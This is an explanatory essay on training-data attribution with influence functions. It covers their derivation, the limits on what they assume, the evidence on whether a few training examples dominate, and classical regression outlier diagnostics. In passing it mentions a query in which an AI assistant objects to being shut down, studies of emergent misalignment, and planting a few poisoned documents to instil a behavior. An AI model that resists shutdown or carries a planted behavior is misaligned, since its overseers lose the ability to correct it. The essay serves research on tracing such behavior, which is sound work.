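# Why a few training points dominate attribution of model behavior, and what robust statistics offers

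## What does it mean to attribute a model's behavior to training examples?

Training-data attribution methods score each example in a model's training set by how much it contributed to something the trained model does. The behavior can be as narrow as misreading one photograph or as broad as habitually refusing medical questions. People use the scores to find mislabeled data, to explain single predictions and, with language models, to find the training texts behind unintended behavior. Statisticians worked out the mathematics in the 1970s to find the few data points on which a fitted line depends.

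### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. A language model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that text, so the loss falls as that probability rises. The training loss, R(θ), is the average loss over all n training examples, and training adjusts θ to make R(θ) small.

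R can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. The gradient of a quantity gives the direction in parameter space in which it increases fastest, and the rate of that increase. At the bottom of a valley, the gradient of R is zero because the gradients of the individual examples cancel, though each of them is generally nonzero. The curvature matrix, or Hessian, H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it measures how sharply R rises in each direction from the bottom. The data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where R rises sharply, but in nearly flat directions the parameters can move far with little increase in loss, so a single example can shift them a long way.

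### The removal effect

Attribution starts from a counterfactual: what would the model have done if this example had never been in the training set? To make that precise, choose a number f(θ) that stands for the behavior, the behavior function. Train once on everything and once without example z. The removal effect of z is the difference:

f(parameters trained without z) − f(parameters trained on all the data)

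The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, which is infeasible for a language model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, distinguish methods that retrain on many subsets of the data from those that estimate the effect from gradients without retraining. Retraining also involves randomness, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to this randomness. The effect is therefore well defined only for a fixed training procedure and random seed, or as an average over seeds.

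The method for avoiding retraining dates to 1972, when Louis Jaeckel described it in a Bell Laboratories memorandum as the "infinitesimal jackknife". Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in 1974, in robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when a few data points are bad. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook applied similar thinking to linear regression, asking which observations change the fit most when deleted. The data sets were tiny by later standards; one example from this literature fitted 10 parameters to 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

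### Deriving the influence function

Take one training example z and give it a little extra weight ε, on top of the 1/n it already has in the average. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimize the reweighted loss

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary trained model. At ε = −1/n the extra weight cancels the example's own share and z is gone. Removal is therefore the far end of a path that begins at the trained model, and the trick is to work out which way the path sets off and then extrapolate in a straight line.

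At a minimum the gradient is zero, and that holds for every ε along the path:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term gives H times dθ/dε, by the chain rule. The second gives ∇L(z), the gradient of the example's loss at the trained parameters; its other piece still carries a factor of ε and vanishes. What remains is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, or

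dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In words, extra weight on z moves the parameters so as to lower the loss on z, a long way in flat directions and a short way in steep ones. One more use of the chain rule carries this over to the behavior:

I(z) = df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence score I(z) of a training example z multiplies the gradient of the behavior function, the inverse of the curvature matrix and the gradient of the example's loss. Removing z from the n training examples changes the behavior by an estimated −I(z)/n.

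Here, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the behavior function, so removing the example should lower it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Other papers don't, so the sign is easy to misread. Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example as the behavior function, so a positive score marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Sindlinger and colleagues define the score by the effect of reducing an example's weight, which flips the sign again.

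For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing half the squared error, and f is θ itself. The fitted value is the mean, 4. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the point 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its score is 6. The formula predicts that deleting this point will shift the mean by −6/5, or −1.2. The true shift is −1.5, from 4 to 2.5, so the prediction has the right sign but is a fifth too small. In linear regression, this fractional shortfall equals the example's leverage, which measures how strongly its label affects the model's prediction for it and is higher when its inputs lie far from the rest.

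In a model with many parameters, the curvature matrix can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful, whereas with one parameter it only rescales the scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful. This was an artifact of pixel values never being negative, which makes any two images overlap. When they included H⁻¹, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

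### Scores for groups

Often the interest is in a set of examples, such as all the data from one source. The derivation goes through just as before with extra weight on the whole set at once, and since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the group's score is simply the sum of its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, note how convenient this is: one can score every example once and then read off the estimate for any subset by adding. (There is an exception. If f is the loss on the removed examples themselves, then f changes with the group and the sum no longer applies.)

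The straight-line extrapolation, though, implicitly assumes that the effects of deleting examples add up. In the five-number example, deleting the 4 alone leaves the mean unchanged and deleting the 10 alone shifts it by −1.5, but deleting both shifts it by −2. So even the exact single effects don't add up to the group effect. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) likewise criticize methods that choose an influential group by taking the top of a ranking, because these methods ignore interactions among examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) keeps the next term of the expansion, and with that term included, the estimated group effect is no longer the sum of the single effects.

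### Turning a refusal or a value into a number

The formula needs the behavior expressed as a number with a usable gradient, which rules out the most natural measures. The share of questions a model refuses, or gets right, depends on a count, so it stays flat as the parameters shift slightly and then jumps. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* when they looked for the training sentences that teach a model to prefer "noticed themselves" to "noticed herself" after a plural subject. Accuracy on such pairs has a gradient of zero or none at all, whereas log-probabilities change smoothly.

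The simplest behavior function for a refusal is therefore the log-probability of a refusing answer. Luo and colleagues studied abstention, where a model declines to answer because no reliable answer exists. They collected 300 questions without reliable answers, paired them with abstaining answers, and used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of those abstaining answers as f. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses a narrower function, the log-probability of the phrase "I can't".

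Both are stand-ins for the behavior, and Habibi and colleagues' results show how loosely a stand-in can track it. Their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refused 62.7 percent of harmful prompts. Yet on one set of harmful prompts, their fitted model of refusal best separated refused from answered prompts at a log-probability near −28 for the refusal wording being scored. If that is a natural logarithm, the probability is less than one in a trillion. The model mostly refuses with different wording. A training example could therefore make "I can't" much more likely without changing the number of refusals, which is why Luo and colleagues judged their interventions by a separate measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which the retrained model abstained.

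A bare log-probability is also a weak measure because it rises with anything that makes the answer more likely, including its language and general style. Taking the difference between two answers' log-probabilities cancels the effects of what they have in common. Dai and colleagues use a margin, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and pass it through a logistic loss, which gives most weight to pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right. The same construction works for comparing a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request. Sindlinger and colleagues first compute an influence score for each sequence, then subtract the incorrect sequence's score from the correct one's. Because the influence formula is linear in ∇f, subtracting at either stage gives the same result, as long as the scores are not rescaled in between.

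Values are harder, since no single sentence has to appear when a model expresses a harmful one. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, let the model speak first. They were after emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen data set) on narrowly harmful data. From the misaligned model they sampled 10 answers to each of 44 questions, and a second language model acting as judge scored every answer from 0 to 9 for how aligned it was. They then subtracted each question's mean score and used what was left as weights:

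∇f = sum over answers of (judge's score − mean score for that question) × ∇ log-probability of the answer

Good and bad answers enter with opposite signs, so whatever all ten share, such as being in English or giving advice, tends to cancel out. With these weights, f rises as the answers become more aligned; if we flipped the signs, it would rise as they became more harmful. Of the constructions, this one seems closest to what people mean by a model's values, but it depends on the judge's idea of harm.

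*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of a concept inside the network as f, rather than a sampled answer. This is possible because f can be any differentiable function of the parameters. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil", and f measures how far the activations point in that direction on a given input. Kowal and colleagues avoid sampled answers because attribution from a single test answer tends to return training examples with similar wording, regardless of what the person asking wanted to explain.

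### What the derivation assumes

The argument holds only if the training loss has a single minimum, training has reached it, and the loss curves upward in every direction from there. If the loss doesn't curve upward in every direction, H may have no inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all three conditions, but neural networks usually meet none of them. They often have more parameters than training examples, so many different settings fit equally well and the loss is completely flat in some directions. Developers also tend to stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum the loss may curve downward.

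The standard fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which approximates H by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature, so adding a small positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction, called damping, guarantees an inverse. The score becomes −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z), where I is the identity matrix. We can always compute this score, but it may no longer estimate the effect of removing z.

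*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining from a new random start ends at different parameters than continuing from the trained ones. The second comes from damping, which penalizes moving away from the trained parameters. The third appears if the original run stopped early, because retraining then includes the effect of training for longer, which is unrelated to the missing example. The last two are the errors from extrapolating linearly and from solving the equations only approximately. Across tasks from regression to language modeling, the first three parts made up most of the gap, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

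So the arithmetic is fine, but the scores measure something other than the effect of removing an example. They measure what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, which is how the trained model would shift if an example were given less weight while the parameters, and the predictions on the training data, stayed close to their current values. Koh and Liang's early result on a small convolutional network that had not converged fits this reading. Predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples, but they measured the "actual" changes by continuing training from the existing parameters, not by retraining from scratch. For a neural network, then, an influence score is best read as the trained model's local sensitivity to an example. It may well predict the effect of deleting the example and retraining, but the derivation no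 longer guarantees this, and only retraining can check it.

### Computing the scores for a language model

The curvature matrix for a model with 52 billion parameters would have more than 10²¹ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Multiplying in the right order removes part of the difficulty. The product of the inverse curvature matrix and ∇f doesn't depend on any training example, so one can compute it once per behavior and then take its dot product with each example's gradient. Koh and Liang approximated that product with LiSSA, a method that makes repeated small corrections. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

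EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models, replaces the iteration with an approximation of the matrix that takes less computation. It ignores curvature between different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds the block from two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Treating the inputs and those gradients as independent makes the block a Kronecker product of the two small matrices, which are easy to invert. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the product's directions (its eigenvectors) but measures the curvature along each one from the data. Damping adds a constant to each measured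 value. Grosse and colleagues found the results about as accurate as LiSSA's and far faster to compute, though they applied the method only to the multilayer perceptron weights in each layer.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature by setting H to the identity matrix. It measures only how closely the example's gradient points in the same direction as the behavior's. Paulo and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two, so the gradients' lengths don't affect the score.

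Another family of methods uses compressed gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a fixed random matrix shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few hundred or thousand, small enough to store for every example, while roughly preserving dot products. TRAK treats the network as linear around its trained parameters, projects the gradients this way, and combines results from a small number of trained checkpoints. TrackStar also projects gradients, and it estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients of training examples and queries vary together, which takes one pass over the training data. It then corrects the gradients for curvature and scales them to equal length so that a few huge ones can't dominate. The families overlap in practice. Paulo and colleagues project each module's gradients to 256 dimensions before taking cosines, and Sindlinger and colleagues run the Kronecker method on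 compressed gradients.

How much the choice of attribution method matters depends on the task. When Paulo and colleagues removed the top- or bottom-scored bad advice and retrained, EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, which was substantially faster, so they used gradient similarity for most of their comparisons between models. Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with an ordinary influence function and 57 seconds by projecting each example's activations onto a concept direction, often with comparable results. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

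## How concentrated is influence on a few training examples?

The claim that a few training examples dominate can mean three different things:

- Shared rankings: the same few examples score highest for many unrelated queries, where a query is the answer or behavior someone is trying to trace. Showing this takes scores for many queries and a measure of how far the rankings agree.
- Concentrated scores: a few examples account for most of the total score for one query. Showing this takes the whole distribution of scores for that query, not just the top of the list.
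- Concentrated effects: removing a few examples changes the behavior. Showing this takes retraining without those examples, and a comparison with removing equally many at random.

These can come apart. If every query had its own dominant example, scores would be concentrated but rankings would not be shared. *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (2025) describes something close to this in a small GPT-2 model trained on 2.37 million next-word predictions. The paper counts "support samples", training samples that push the prediction of a particular token up or down. For 58 percent of tokens there were fewer than ten, yet 54 percent of all training samples were support samples for some token. (Many of those tokens probably just occur rarely in so small a corpus.)

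### The first measurement in large language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to measure how concentrated the scores are in large language models. They used models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from a sentence about measuring inflation to a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For each query they scored more than 5 million sequences of 512 tokens, sampled from the pretraining data without filtering. They then fitted several distributions used for extreme values to the top 500 scores, the highest 0.01 percent. A power law fitted best for most queries, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject it.

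In a power law, the share of sequences scoring above x is proportional to x^(−a), for some a > 0. Doubling x always divides this share by 2^a. Very high scores are therefore rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

The same team also found that in the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They call this a very crude measure because it ignores negative scores. They suspect that it understates the concentration, since counting only positive scores inflates the total if many small scores are random and mostly cancel out.

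Even so, they concluded that influence is diffuse, because individual scores were small in absolute terms. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence scoring above 1. The answers contained far more information than that, so a handful of sequences could not have taught the model to give them. Also, 1 percent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000 sequences.

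Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, states that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence, but that influence is "still diffuse". If "small fraction" means 1 percent, the first claim is true only of the most concentrated queries.

Single sequences may matter more in smaller models. One query was a joke answer in which Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada and Nickelback is the official government band. For this answer, a text about Nickelback's Grammy nomination had an influence score of 2.57 in the 810-million-parameter model, while the sequence shown for the 52-billion-parameter model, a political satire, scored 0.096. Scores were also higher in the smaller model for the four other queries with scores for both models, though these examples are hand-picked and not always the top-ranked sequences.

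### What a power-law tail does to averages and rankings

The exponent a determines how far an average can be trusted. A pure power law has a finite mean only if a is above 1, and a finite variance only if a is above 2. Grosse and colleagues report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for their three heaviest-tailed queries and state that the standard deviation is infinite for these. That is right if their exponents describe the probability density, because a is then one lower, at 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57. But the formula they print uses the reported exponent as a, which would make all three variances finite, though the tails would still be heavy.

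In practice, infinite variance means that the measured variance, though finite for any finite data set, keeps growing as one scans more sequences, because a rare huge score can always turn up and outweigh all the earlier ones. The average influence of all the documents from one website, for example, can then depend on whether they include one such sequence.

Small estimation errors will rarely change which example ranks first, but they easily reshuffle the order further down, because the gaps between scores shrink. The score at rank r is roughly proportional to r^(−1/a). With a = 1.28, the first score is typically about 1.7 times the second, while the 100th is less than 1 percent above the 101st.

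The top score also grows with the number of sequences scanned. At the same exponent, scanning ten times as many raises the typical top score about sixfold. A scan of part of a corpus will therefore probably miss its most influential sequences, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge about their own scan. From the fitted tails, they estimated that for most queries they would have to scan about 5 million random sequences to find ten as influential as the top ten they found by first filtering the corpus for word overlap with the query.

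### Factual questions and reasoning questions

Scores might be more concentrated for some tasks than for others. A model might learn a fact from the few documents that state it, but a method of calculation from thousands of worked examples. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for each answer. To compare long answers with short ones, they divided the scores by the amount of information in the answer.

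Individual documents usually had less influence on the reasoning answers than on the factual ones, and that influence varied less from question to question. Both differences were greater in the larger model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of factual questions but only 7.4 percent of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The documents that ranked high for the slope questions often contained code or a formula for computing a slope.

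When Ruis and colleagues looked at relative shares, however, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts. For questions the 35-billion-parameter model got right, scores fell with rank a little more steeply for reasoning (a slope of −0.36 on logarithmic axes) than for facts (−0.32), so the top documents for reasoning had a larger share of a smaller total. Noise may explain some of this, since the top document for the reasoning question with the steepest slope was a listing for a lunar eclipse in 1946. But noise should affect the factual questions just as much. One possible explanation is that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, which spreads the influence over many documents.

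Both slopes correspond to an *a* near 3, a thinner tail than any of the three that Grosse and colleagues single out. On average, the top 5 percent of positively scored documents held only about 20 percent of the positive influence. The team cautions that 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data. If the models learned arithmetic from a few rare documents, the sample could have missed them, and reasoning would look diffuse when it isn't. The team thinks this is unlikely for something as common as subtraction and multiplication, and I think the slope formulas near the top of the lists are also evidence against it.

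### Do the same examples rank high for every query?

Ruis and colleagues also found that rankings were shared between questions within a type of task but hardly at all between unrelated facts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores of all 5 million documents had an average correlation of 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions (0.03 in the larger model). Some of the agreement came from similar formatting, which seems to explain most of it for linear equations. The rankings also depended on the model. The two models' scores for the same question had an average correlation of only 0.02. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that the most and least influential pieces of bad advice differed from model to model.

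Other work finds that different test examples share influential training examples much more. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of influence functions on images. The top-scoring training images are often mislabeled or unusual, and the same ones tend to rank highly for many different test images.

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training segments' attribution scores are shared across a music generator's outputs. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second music segments, generated 480 clips with each, and scored every segment for every clip. After putting the clips' scores on a common scale, they averaged each segment's scores over all 480 clips and calculated how much of the total variance this average explained. It would explain 0.2 percent by chance, but it actually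 explained between 1.4 and 65 percent.

Much of that range came from the attribution method. For InspireMusic-1.5B, the shared part was 2.2 percent with one version of TRAK and 65 percent with TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. A list that looks the same for every query may therefore be due more to the method than to the model. The shared scores tracked how closely a segment's gradient pointed in the direction shared by the gradients of all the generated clips. They barely tracked gradient size, although the usual explanation for such lists is that some examples have very large gradients.

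### When does removing a few examples change the behavior?

The clearest evidence that single examples can matter comes from image classifiers. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that when many kinds of image are rare, a model has to memorize its only example of a kind to do well on others like it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested this by training thousands of networks on random 70 percent subsets of the data and comparing the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. An image counted as memorized if training on it raised the chance of labeling it correctly by at least 25 percentage points.

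They then looked for memorized training images that also raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, 1,462 test images, only 2.9 percent of the test set, had at least one such training image. Of these, 1,298 had exactly one, so they depended strongly on a single example. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

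On the smaller CIFAR-100 data set, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in such pairs, at most about a thousand, and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72 to 45 percent. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, nearly all of it because of those 888 images.

A habit such as refusing requests, or a rule of grammar, applies to far more cases than a single lookalike. When Dai and colleagues removed the most influential of the sentences that bear only indirectly on a grammatical rule, accuracy fell more than after matched random removals in all 75 comparisons, which covered 15 rules and five models. The ranking had clearly found sentences that matter, but the set removed was large, at 20,000 sentences in a follow-up on two of the rules. By contrast, Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that deliberately planting a small, roughly constant number of documents can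 instil a behavior in language models of different sizes.

### From concentrated scores to concentrated effects

The predicted effect of removing a group of examples depends on the sum of their scores, not their share of the total, and using the sum assumes that the examples' effects add up. Suppose the positive scores for a query add up to 100, the negative scores add up to −95, and ten examples have positive scores adding up to 30. Those ten hold 30 percent of the positive influence, but their combined score is six times the net total of 5. If all the scores were a thousand times smaller, the shares would be the same, but removing the ten would make almost no difference.

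Removal tests by Han and colleagues show that the shared part's percentage of the variance in scores can be a poor guide to how much the top-scoring segments affect the model. For each of two attribution methods, they removed the 3,000 segments with the highest shared scores, a tenth of the data, and fine-tuned again. The shared part made up 11 to 40 percent of the variance with plain gradient dot products, but only 2 to 4 percent with TRAK. Yet removing the segments TRAK chose reduced the likelihood of the generated clips more in all four models. The largest drop, compared with random removal, was only about 2 percent in per-token probability.

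The estimation method can also produce concentration by design. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates how random subsets of the training data affect an answer, then solves for the individual example scores that best fit those effects. There are far more examples than subsets, so many solutions fit equally well. The method picks one by penalizing the sum of the absolute scores, which sets most of them to exactly zero. For pretraining data, a typical query had about 55 examples with nonzero scores out of more than a million. For fine-tuning data, the number was between about 17,000 and 81,000.

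The penalty favors short lists whether or not the true influence is concentrated, so the pretraining figure doesn't by itself establish extreme concentration. A direct check on the pretrained models gave weak support. Dagli and colleagues trained the models briefly on the top 10, 20 or 50 examples and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with the change after training on random examples. The difference was never larger than 0.0125, and in two of twelve cases it had the wrong sign.

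A small group of training examples can matter even when influence scores are evenly spread. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a language model on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For a unique record, the most influential training example had on average 9.1 times the influence of the second most influential. For records with four near-duplicates in the data, the ratio was only 1.3, because the near-duplicates shared the influence. Yet the model reproduced the answers to those records far more closely than the answers to unique ones. Removing any one of the five would change little, since the others contain almost the same answer, and a ranking of single examples doesn't show what removing all five would do.

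## Why do outliers get the highest scores?

An outlier departs from the pattern of the other examples because its label is far from the model's prediction, its inputs are unusual, or both. In linear regression, the influence score is a product of these two things, so we can see exactly why an outlier ranks highest. The same algebra shows that the score can badly understate the outlier's effect.

### Residual times position

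Linear regression predicts each label y as a weighted sum of the example's inputs x, and picks the weights b that minimize the sum of squared errors. Put the inputs in a matrix X with one row per example, and the labels in a column y. The solution is b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the predictions ŷ on the training data are

ŷ = Py, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call P the hat matrix, because it puts the hat on y. (They usually write it H, but P avoids confusion with the curvature matrix.) Hoaglin and Welsch, in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, use it to find how strongly each label affects each prediction. Its diagonal entry for an example is that example's leverage, h. If the label rises by 1, the example's own prediction rises by h. For a straight line,

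h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / (the sum of (x − x̄)² over all n examples)

where x̄ is the mean of x. Leverage therefore depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, show that every leverage lies between 0 and 1 and that the leverages add up to p, the number of parameters. The average is therefore p/n, and they flag anything above twice that. At h = 1 the fit passes exactly through the point whatever its label, which amounts to spending one parameter on a single example.

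The residual is e = y − ŷ. For half the squared error, the gradient of an example's loss is −e x and the curvature matrix is XᵀX/n. Putting these into the influence formula gives the estimated change in b when the example is removed:

−(XᵀX)⁻¹ x e

The residual e measures how badly the model fits the example. The other factor, (XᵀX)⁻¹x, measures how unusual the example's input is, giving more weight to distance in directions where the other inputs vary little.

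The exact change is this estimate divided by 1 − h. To see why, fit the model without the example and call its prediction there ŷ₋. Adding the example back with the label ŷ₋ would change nothing, since it would fit perfectly. Now move the label from ŷ₋ to its real value y. By the definition of leverage, the prediction moves by h(y − ŷ₋), which leaves a residual of

e = (1 − h)(y − ŷ₋)

So the residual e is only 1 − h times the error the model would make on the example without training on it. Moving the label changed b by (XᵀX)⁻¹x(y − ŷ₋), and y − ŷ₋ equals e/(1 − h). The first-order estimate uses e instead of e/(1 − h).

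### Six points

Suppose five points lie on the line y = x, at x = 1 to 5, and a sixth lies at (10, 0). The least-squares line through all six has a slope of −0.148. The last two columns of the table give the change in slope when each point is removed, first estimated with the influence formula and then calculated by refitting.

| Point | Residual e | Leverage h | Cook's distance | Estimated change in slope | Actual change in slope |
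|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.97 | 0.364 | 0.42 | −0.123 | −0.193 |
| (2, 2) | −0.82 | 0.259 | 0.04 | −0.035 | −0.047 |
| (3, 3) | 0.33 | 0.193 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| (4, 4) | 1.48 | 0.167 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| (5, 5) | 2.62 | 0.180 | 0.23 | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| (10, 0) | −1.64 | 0.836 | 10.2 | 0.188 | 1.148 |

Without the sixth point, the line predicts 10 at x = 10, where the label is 0. The point has a leverage of 0.836, so including it lowers the prediction by 8.36, to 1.64. Its residual is therefore only −1.64, smaller in size than the 2.62 at (5, 5), which lies exactly on the true line. Someone who looked for the outlier using only residuals would delete (5, 5), and the slope would fall to −0.2. Welsch and Kuh argue for studying deletion as well as residuals because some of the most influential points have small residuals.

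Removing (10, 0) restores the slope of 1, a change of 1.148. The influence formula predicts 0.188, which is too small by a factor of 6.1, or 1/(1 − 0.836).

High leverage or a bad label alone does not guarantee a high score. If the sixth point were (10, 10), its leverage would still be 0.836, but its residual would be zero, so removing it would not change the fitted line. The point would still be useful, because spread-out inputs make the slope estimate more precise. If the sixth point instead had a very wrong label at x = 3, the middle of the other five inputs, it would shift the line up or down without changing the slope. It would then have the highest score for the intercept and a score of zero for the slope.

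### The classical diagnostics

A raw residual is a poor guide because high leverage shrinks it. The studentized residual corrects for this by dividing by the residual's own standard error:

t = e / (s√(1 − h))

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. For (10, 0) this gives t = −2, the largest in size of the six. It is also the largest value possible with six points and two parameters, because the outlier inflates s. A second version, t*, avoids that by estimating s without the example in question; call that estimate s₋.

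The deletion diagnostics combine residual and leverage:

- DFBETAS measures the change in one coefficient in units of its standard error. It equals (b_j − b_j without the example) / (s₋√c_j), where c_j is the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹.
- DFFITS measures the change in the example's own prediction in the same way, and equals t*√(h/(1 − h)).
- Cook's distance measures how far all the coefficients move together. It equals (t²/p) × h/(1 − h).

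For (10, 0), Cook's distance is (4/2) × 5.1 = 10.2. DFFITS and DFBETAS are infinite because the other five points lie exactly on a line, which makes s₋ zero. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) judges the distance against the confidence region for the coefficients, the set of values that are plausible given the data. Cook would like every deletion to leave the coefficients well inside the 10 percent region, but deleting (10, 0) moves them to the edge of the 97 percent region.

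Cook also shows that two equally influential points can look very different. A studentized residual of 1 at a leverage of 0.9 gives the same Cook's distance as a studentized residual of 5.2 at a leverage of 0.25, but only the second point would look like an outlier. In a data set on US employment from 1947 to 1962, the year with the greatest Cook's distance was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. It had neither the largest studentized residual nor the highest leverage, so someone checking each measure separately would have missed it.

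A manual page from the software company SAS, *Influence Diagnostics* (SAS Institute, 1999), gives another example, a curve fitted to 19 observations of the US population. The first and last observations have the same leverage, 0.387, but the last has a larger residual (3.99, compared with −1.11) and so a larger DFFITS (1.58, compared with −0.39). Its DFFITS is the largest of all. The largest residual, −6.63, is nearer the middle, at an observation with a leverage of 0.118 and a DFFITS of only −1.17. The page recommends a closer look whenever t* exceeds 2 in size, DFFITS exceeds 2√(p/n), or DFBETAS exceeds 2/√n.

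These cut-offs pick out points to examine, not to delete. Welsch and Kuh list recording mistakes and measurement errors among the causes of a high value, but also valid observations that carry information found nowhere else in the data, and patterns that show the model has the wrong form.

### Top of the ranking, yet underestimated

Outliers can get the highest scores even though the scores underestimate their effects, because a ranking compares examples with each other, while underestimation compares an example's score with the actual effect of removing it. In the table, (10, 0) ranks first by both the estimate and refitting. Its estimated effect is 1.5 times that of the runner-up, (1, 1), while its effect measured by refitting is 6 times as large. The scores underestimate every point's effect, but the outlier's by far the most, because its leverage is highest.

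The formula falls short because it measures the slope's sensitivity while the outlier still has its full weight and is largely holding the line in place. Welsch and Kuh showed that the sensitivity at any weight w between 0 and 1 is the sensitivity at full weight divided by (1 − (1 − w)h)². For (10, 0), the sensitivity is 0.188 at full weight and 7.0 at zero weight, and its average over all weights between them is exactly 1.148. Halving the outlier's weight moves the slope only from −0.148 to 0.014. At a tenth of its weight the slope is still 0.54, so removing the last tenth accounts for about 40 percent of the total change. Robust refitting, which lowers the weights of suspicious points, would therefore have to lower this point's weight almost to zero.

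An outlier can even be so extreme that it no longer has the highest influence score. If the sixth point moves from (10, 0) to (20, 0), its leverage rises to 0.967 and its residual shrinks to −0.66. The estimated effect of removing it on the slope is then 0.038, slightly smaller in size than the −0.041 for the ordinary point (1, 1), which would now rank first. The actual effects are 1.13 for the outlier and −0.055 for (1, 1), so removing the outlier changes the slope about 20 times as much.

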